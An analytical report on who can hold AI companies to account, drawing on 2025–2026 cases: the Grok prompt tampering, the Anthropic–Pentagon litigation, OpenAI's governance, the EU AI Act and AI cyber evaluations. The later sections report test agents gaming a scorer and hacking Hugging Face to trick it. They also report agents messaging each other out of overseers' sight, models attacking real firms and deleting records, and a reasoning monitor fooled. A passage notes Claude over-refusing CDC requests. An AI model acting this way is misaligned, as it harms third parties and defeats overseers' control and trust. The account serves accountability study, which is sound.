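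X had made an image editor available to everyone on its network, so users needed no skill, special software or downloaded model. They could also share the pictures with an audience on the same network. On 9 January 2026, after widespread protests, X limited the feature in public replies to paying subscribers. Days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes made sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the person had not agreed.

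Grok's maker had all the control that supporters of restriction value in a closed model. It could have prevented the abuse but acted only under pressure. The benefit of a closed model therefore depends on what its controller wants and on who can force it to act.

### How a few companies' choices shape misuse

*Video Deepfake Abuse*, a paper from December 2025, examines whether the makers of open-weight models bear the same kind of responsibility. When AI image generators became realistic in 2022, people could have used any of several to make intimate pictures without consent, but most of the abuse relied on a small number of models. Their developers had trained them on web data that included pornography, released the weights, and added too few safeguards. The paper finds the same pattern with video in 2025, when a few open-weight generators became the main tools for making realistic abuse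 videos.

The paper holds both model developers and the websites that distribute models responsible. Developers decide what goes into the training data and what safeguards a model has when they release it. The websites decide whether to host altered versions built specifically to make such videos. The paper argues that both groups could foresee the result and that, although no defence is perfect, their decisions will substantially affect how easy this abuse is in future.

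If the most popular model had been trained without pornography, some abusers would have switched to another model or trained the missing material back in. But each step takes time or skill, or reduces quality. Most people who make a fake nude of a classmate are not skilled engineers, and they use tools that others have made easy. Tse and colleagues also reported that leaving harmful material out of the original training data resists tampering better than adding refusals afterwards. Models already in circulation will stay there, so the most important choices concern future models.

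If the paper is right, the two claims about AI are harder to separate than they first appear, because the same abuse could support both fear of the public and fear of unaccountable companies. A member of the public makes the video, so a count of incidents would record it as public misuse. But the number of such videos depends largely on decisions at a few companies, which the victims had no part in and can seldom challenge.

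Both sides could even agree on a remedy for sexual imagery, which is to have developers and hosting sites clean their training data or remove tools built for abuse. They would not have to close their models to do this, because a developer can recognise the dangerous material and do without it. A court or regulator can question a handful of companies, but it cannot pursue every teenager with a phone. The same remedy would do much less against fraud, since a model learns to write both convincing scams and messages to customers from the same ordinary letters.

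## Cases that show who can overrule an AI company

A court or regulator can correct an AI company only if it learns what the company did and has the power to make it stop. One well-documented case is enough to show that such a check exists, or that it failed. But cases can't show how often checks work, because most cases become public only when someone notices a decision and objects. Secret instructions that nobody detects and reckless plans that a board quietly stops leave no case to study.

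The same four questions apply to every case: who made the decision, whom they told, who could reverse it, and what consequence followed.

### Grok and "white genocide"

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok discussed "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X asked it about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's pay. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and also got a reply about "white genocide". She told the Associated Press that someone seemed to have hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it appear too often.

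xAI gave its explanation the next day. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and had got around the company's review process to do it. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or mention any punishment.

Grok's replies were public, so outsiders could check them and see that they stopped, but had no way to check who had changed the prompt or whether Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, had known about it. Musk grew up in South Africa and had made similar claims himself, which made people suspicious but doesn't show that he ordered the change. Some of the replies included the claim that Grok's creators had told it to accept the genocide as real, but chatbots often produce false explanations of their own behaviour.

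If xAI's account is true, one employee could alter what a chatbot told the public, and the company corrected the change only after users noticed. If the account is false, someone with more authority made the change and avoided the blame. No outside body has publicly established which happened. xAI had also blamed an employee three months earlier, when users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

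The main consequence in May was embarrassment, which led xAI to start publishing Grok's prompts. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, outsiders could see from the prompts that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that xAI then deleted the line. But xAI put much of the blame on a separate code update, which outsiders had not been able to see because xAI chose what to publish.

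The May insertion was also unusually easy to catch. In Velez and colleagues' trial of stealth persuasion, a subtler instruction made users only slightly more likely to call the assistant biased.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Much more is known about Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its documents. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

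American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI could make possible.

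On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, using a power Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might declare the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem contradictory, since they treat the same company as both a sabotage risk and essential to national security.

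Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence.

The president and one cabinet member, Hegseth, made the decision. Anthropic learned of it from their posts and received a formal letter five days later. Hegseth also notified committees of Congress, but his letters did not describe what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it had sued. Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the government's whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, which he wrote after the president and Hegseth had announced the decision.

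Within a week of the order, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies had begun to cut off Claude. People who fear AI-enabled coups value officials' ability to refuse orders, but officials had little reason to refuse this one, which only required them to stop using a product.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describe both outcomes.

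| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, one judge | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law that Hegseth used | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes, unlawfully | No |
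| Was the designation justified? | No, the government had no good reason to expect sabotage | Yes, the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a security risk |
| Effect | Struck down this designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it |

The judges disagreed partly because they were worried about different things. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco examined whether Anthropic could interfere with the military's copy of Claude. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks, change the model or switch it off, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

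The majority in Washington was more concerned about what the model itself might do. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

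This fear has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal in the middle of a battle would be far worse. But any company's model might refuse or fail. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in itself than other black-box models, which left only its argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

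The government's conduct weakens that argument. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, which the company had released only to selected organisations.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the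 request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

Judicial review was slow, whatever the full court does. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. The designation therefore stayed in force for more than six months before they ruled on it. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to appeal. Anthropic says the Pentagon's actions have cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

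### Who was restraining whom?

Anthropic's supporters see a company that refused to help a government do something dangerous, as a soldier or an official might. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties organisations, told the Washington court how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and how dangerous AI tools could be when applied to it. Staff of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, also filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting the company.

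The opposite reading is that an unelected company tried to set military policy. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline to do business with it.

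Forethought wants military AI to refuse unlawful orders, but Anthropic wanted to rule out uses that Congress had not banned. No voter or legislator chose Anthropic's two limits, and its executives could have chosen different ones. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, a few executives would have had a say in particular operations. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

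That offer is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic had a veto. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could still build them. Its refusal did little to protect Americans from surveillance for the same reason. Competition between AI companies weakens any one company's power over a government, including its power to restrain that government.

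If only one company had a model good enough for the military, its terms of service would limit what an elected government could do, and the objection to unelected executives would be much stronger.

In this case, the government held more of the power. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but she found that the government acted illegally by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, banning it from every federal agency and forbidding defence contractors to do any business with it. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns that the Washington ruling exposes other American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. An AI company that has watched this happen may give in quietly, and then there would be no court case to show it.

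### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A company's own directors and shareholders can sometimes overrule its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. At the time, a charity controlled the company, and the charity's directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors.

Four of the six directors made the decision. They told Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, only shortly before they told the public, and gave the staff little explanation.

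Nobody had the formal power to overrule OpenAI's board when it removed Altman. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Microsoft offered the employees jobs. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

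The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted within its authority, but hastily and without a full inquiry, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot judge whether the directors had good reasons to remove him.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The employees could force its reversal because OpenAI could not operate without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode this kind of dependence. If AI did most of the research, a threat to resign would be much less effective. A board might then find it easier to remove a chief executive, but a chief executive who controlled the AI might also find it easier to ignore the board.

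### OpenAI's restructuring

Public officials had more success with OpenAI than its directors did. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would end the charity's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, have legal authority over charities. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control.

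The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, while employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can stop a model's release.

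This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the attorneys general could question OpenAI and go to court if they disliked the answers. The foundation may be a weaker check, because when the new structure began, all but one of its directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise.

The attorneys general had this authority only because OpenAI had started as a charity. They had no comparable authority over Google or Meta, which have always been for-profit companies.

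### The trust and the founders at Anthropic

Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes two separate sources of control, which Fortune explained that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the board. A single share owned by the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

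People who buy the shares will have almost no control over the company. Even if all the shareholders other than the founders voted together, they would have only 49.9 per cent and would lose any vote that a simple majority decides. The founders can give away the 80 per cent of their wealth that they have pledged without losing voting control. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

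Investors who could replace Anthropic's board might push it to release models sooner or to accept contracts it had refused on principle. The company's structure makes that much harder, but it also means that shareholders cannot correct a bad decision by the founders.

Anthropic's trust is supposed to be able to overrule the company. Unlike the founders, the trustees have no shares of their own to protect, and they choose most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies, the founders' block of votes could greatly affect whether such a change passes.

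The trust has not yet faced a public crisis like the one at OpenAI. That episode is a reason to be cautious about any structure that exists mainly on paper, since the trustees might also find that the staff and the largest investors oppose them.

### The White House commitment

The American government has mostly chosen to rely on AI companies' internal arrangements, though governments do not have to. In May 2026 Trump cancelled a ceremony for an order on AI because he disliked the text and feared it would hinder the American lead over China. Fortune (2026) reports that he later signed an order without a ceremony, setting up a voluntary collaboration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

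The 29 September commitment was also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Under the AI deal, the companies wrote down what they would do, and their own boards would judge whether they had done it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes Trump calling the deal "almost like a constitution in a way", but a constitution limits the people in power and usually lets a court enforce the limits.

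Open Magazine describes some of the audits as external and independent. An outside auditor can find faults that a company's own staff would miss or ignore, but if the auditor reports only to the board, the board can ignore those faults too. No public body can punish a breach, so someone at Anthropic or OpenAI who broke the commitment would face, at most, bad publicity.

The White House was considering whether to make the commitment legally binding. If it did, the internal controls might be a useful first step, since a regulator can more easily inspect a company that already keeps records. The American government has also shown that it can act without such a law. In June it got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken off the market within hours, and it put far more pressure on Anthropic over the Pentagon contract than it has on any company over this commitment.

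### What the European Union can do

The European Commission has had stronger formal powers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their makers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

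The fixed sum of €15 million exceeds 3 per cent of turnover only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. That is a serious fine, but a company that expected to earn much more by releasing a model early might still decide to pay it, whereas it could not pay to avoid an order to leave the market.

The first tests of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems. The Commission had already asked them how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Some lawyers argue that the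 AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have no power over a model until its maker puts it on the market. That would exclude the models that worry Forethought most, the ones a company uses internally and never sells.

The Commission's access to a model can also depend on another government. In the spring of 2026 it wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos. PPC Land, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic said it needed permission from the US government, which opposed sharing the model widely with other governments, so the Commission had to ask Washington. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, so the obstacle did not arise in every case.

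Since August the Commission has had the legal power to demand an evaluation, but a company might still receive conflicting orders from the EU and the US government. The Commission could respond by barring the model from Europe. European hospitals and banks would then lose a tool for finding flaws in their software, while the company would keep the model and its American customers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

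Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators see more of their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, would get access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

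Nobody outside xAI could determine who changed Grok's instructions and who approved the change. Someone with this kind of access, who can read internal records and talk to staff, has a much better chance of finding out. Such access could also help detect secret loyalties, which are very hard to find by testing a model from outside.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly accurate, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR works at Anthropic with the company's consent. It can question the company and publish what it thinks, but it can't stop a release or impose a fine.

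An outside evaluator such as METR doesn't necessarily need the power to overrule a company if others act on its findings, as a parliament may act on an ombudsman's report. A critical METR report could prompt the European Commission to open an investigation, or give Anthropic's trustees a reason to replace directors. In the United States it would be less clear who had to act on the report, because the commitment signed at the White House leaves the response to the company's own board.

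## Security tests, incidents and dependence on a few suppliers

Keeping the strongest models in few hands makes the world safer if the public could do serious harm with them and the people who hold them can keep them under control. Hacking is a good test of both conditions, because researchers can measure a model's ability by letting it attack a simulated network, and in 2026 several companies' models broke into real ones.

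### How much better models have become at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into on its own. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

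AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's computer security agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger protection and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power.

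Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra could not expect the same help. But people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the result is a fair guide to how much an equally capable one would help an attacker. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

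AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate would multiply task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

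### What defenders did with early access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations instead of releasing it. Willison (2026) recounts that Anthropic did this because the software industry needed time to prepare for a model this good at finding and exploiting flaws (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*).

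Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in just over six weeks. Finding flaws used to be the slowest step, but now people could not check, report and patch them as quickly as they were found. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

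Anthropic chose the partners and published the count, which includes flaws that may not have been fixed. More importantly, the partners might have found these flaws without Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding weaknesses in software from exploiting known ones to break in. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

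The evidence on finding weaknesses is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

The partners' accounts differ too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. These accounts are compatible if earlier tools had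 already found most of curl's flaws. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered, which would save scarce human time.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level to Anthropic's model in AISI's tests and became the second model to finish one of its full attack simulations. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was still clearly better at exploitation, and that many comparisons missed this because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Either way, one company's restraint does little if a competitor soon sells a similar model. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a cyber catastrophe.

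### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks, with their safeguards reduced and their internet access supposedly blocked. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this.

OpenAI runs many copies of a model at once, each as a separate agent with its own task. These agents found a way to leave one another messages in a file-sharing system. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, identified 1,200 agents that used this message board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

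The agents had already got the answers to their tasks by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past.

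OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the file-sharing system. Security staff repaired it and testing resumed, but the people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board. The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

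### The incidents at the other companies

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake.

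In one case Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's systems and stopped when it identified them as real. A wider search in August found a fourth case, from January.

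Similar incidents at Meta and Google became public through the press. The table shows how long each took to come out.

| Company | When it happened | How it came to light inside the company | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July | OpenAI's security alert on 19 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic (three cases) | From April | Anthropic's review on 23 and 24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
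| Anthropic (fourth case) | January | Anthropic's second search in August | September, from Anthropic |
| Meta | Before August | The testing firm says it told the companies in late July | Early August, from the press |
| Google | May | The testing firm says it told the companies in late July | 18 September, from the press |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their main incidents one day and six days, respectively, after learning of them. Google's case stayed private for about seven weeks after the testing firm notified the company. Google did tell the three organisations that its model had entered, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Discovery was slow in almost every case, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

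Google also said that its model stopped each time it identified a company it had accessed as real. One good outcome is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. Anthropic re-ran its research model from points in the transcript and found that it continued attacking in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped originally by chance.

Tests run by a public body have gone wrong too. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests. In this case the internet access was deliberate, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Moving the most dangerous tests from companies to governments would not by itself have prevented these accidents.

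### Who answered for the incidents

The companies explained themselves, but mostly on their own terms. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, but limited the work to the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warning signs in May and June, some of which OpenAI described in its own account. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. Meta confirmed its incident after press reports and promised a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

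In July Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had reason to think everything was simulated. It withdrew much of this explanation in September, after retesting Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model usually still attacked unless the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks.

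This correction counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also shows the weakness of letting a company judge itself. Anthropic at first blamed the fault mainly on a badly configured test, and outsiders had no records with which to dispute that explanation.

In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta, calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and arguing for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. In December the European Commission was only preparing to open formal investigations. In Bovens's terms, the companies explained themselves, but for months no forum with the power to impose consequences judged them.

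The incidents are good evidence against trusting a few companies to look after dangerous models unsupervised, but much weaker evidence for giving the models to everyone. All of these models were running with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. If anyone could download an equally capable model, many more people could run it without safeguards, and some would not monitor it at all. Anthropic found its cases because it had kept the records in one place, whereas nobody could search the records of everyone who had downloaded a model.

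### One fault, many users

Irregular, a security-testing firm, built the tests that had the open connection behind Anthropic's cases. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached outside organisations in Irregular's tests, and Google's incident happened in one too. ComplexDiscovery notes that the OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Four competing developers had hired the same firm, so competing with each other did not protect them from its mistake.

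This is a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals each rely on an AI system that fails on one day in a hundred. If they use different systems that fail independently, both fail on the same day with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or about once in 27 years. If they use the same system, both fail together on one day in a hundred, or three to four times a year. Each hospital has as many bad days as before, but on those days it can no longer send patients to the other.

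The same applies to errors. If every bank checks loans with one model, an applicant it misjudges cannot get a fair assessment by trying another bank. Using different models helps less than it seems to if the models share faults, such as their slant towards Beijing when they answer in Chinese. In Irregular's tests, models from four developers also all went on to attack real organisations.

A check can make the same mistake as the system it checks, so it is most useful when it reasons differently. Anthropic tested whether AI monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. They would have caught the others, and newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

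Outages are easier to see. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off all users of both models at once, although neither model had malfunctioned. Customers who had a second supplier or ran their own open-weight model could keep working.

A compromised model is the worst case because the service keeps working. An attacker who secretly alters a widely used model can reach all its users through a product they trust, and a secret loyalty planted by an insider would spread the same way.

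### Stolen weights and insiders

Restricting access to a model's weights works only as long as nobody steals them. A thief who copies the weights gets everything an open release would provide, while honest users still don't have them.

Meta lost control of a restricted model in early 2023. It gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online. The credits that Project Glasswing's partners receive suggest that they use the model through Anthropic's servers. If so, they have no weights to leak, and the risk is instead that the weights leak from Anthropic's own systems.

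The Hugging Face incident raises doubts about how secure such systems are. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents turned back to the company's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI says this did not affect customers' data. It has reported no theft of weights and has since tightened control over them. But the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, and someone using a similar model to steal weights would have known what to look for.

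The agents also started inside OpenAI's systems, as an employee would, whereas an outside thief would first have to get in. Staff who test models often use versions with few safeguards so that they can measure what the models can do, and one of them could use such a version to attack somebody. OpenAI's monitoring failed for days to detect hundreds of agents attacking another company, so it might easily have missed one employee directing a few. OpenAI says it now monitors the agents' reasoning, tools and actions much more closely, which should make it easier to catch attacks by agents, whether or not an employee is directing them.

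### How long a head start lasts

A restricted release protects defenders only until attackers get a comparable model. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, attackers would have an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026.

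It might not hold. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jump in ability. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight developers followed the old trend four to seven months behind, they would need

7 + 4 = 11 months to 7 + 7 = 14 months

to match it, which would give defenders until somewhere between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the jump widens this to between 7 and 20 months. A faster trend would shorten it, and a theft could end the head start on the first day.

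Defenders do not benefit from all of this time, because somebody first has to find each flaw, check it, write a patch and install it. The next table shows how many days a system is safe before attackers catch up, or how many days it stays exposed after they do. The delays are invented but plausible, and a month counts as 30 days.

| System | Days needed to find, check, patch and install | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 14 months |
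|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser that updates itself | 70 | 50 days to spare | 140 days to spare | 350 days to spare |
| Hospital records system | 210 | 90 days exposed | Just in time | 210 days to spare |
| Water plant that rarely stops for repairs | 515 | 395 days exposed | 305 days exposed | 95 days exposed |

A short restriction is enough for the browser, which is safe under every assumption, while the water plant is exposed under all of them. The length of the lag matters most for systems like the hospital's. Quicker patching can help such a system as much as a longer restriction. If the hospital installed patches 90 days sooner, it would be safe even with a four-month lag.

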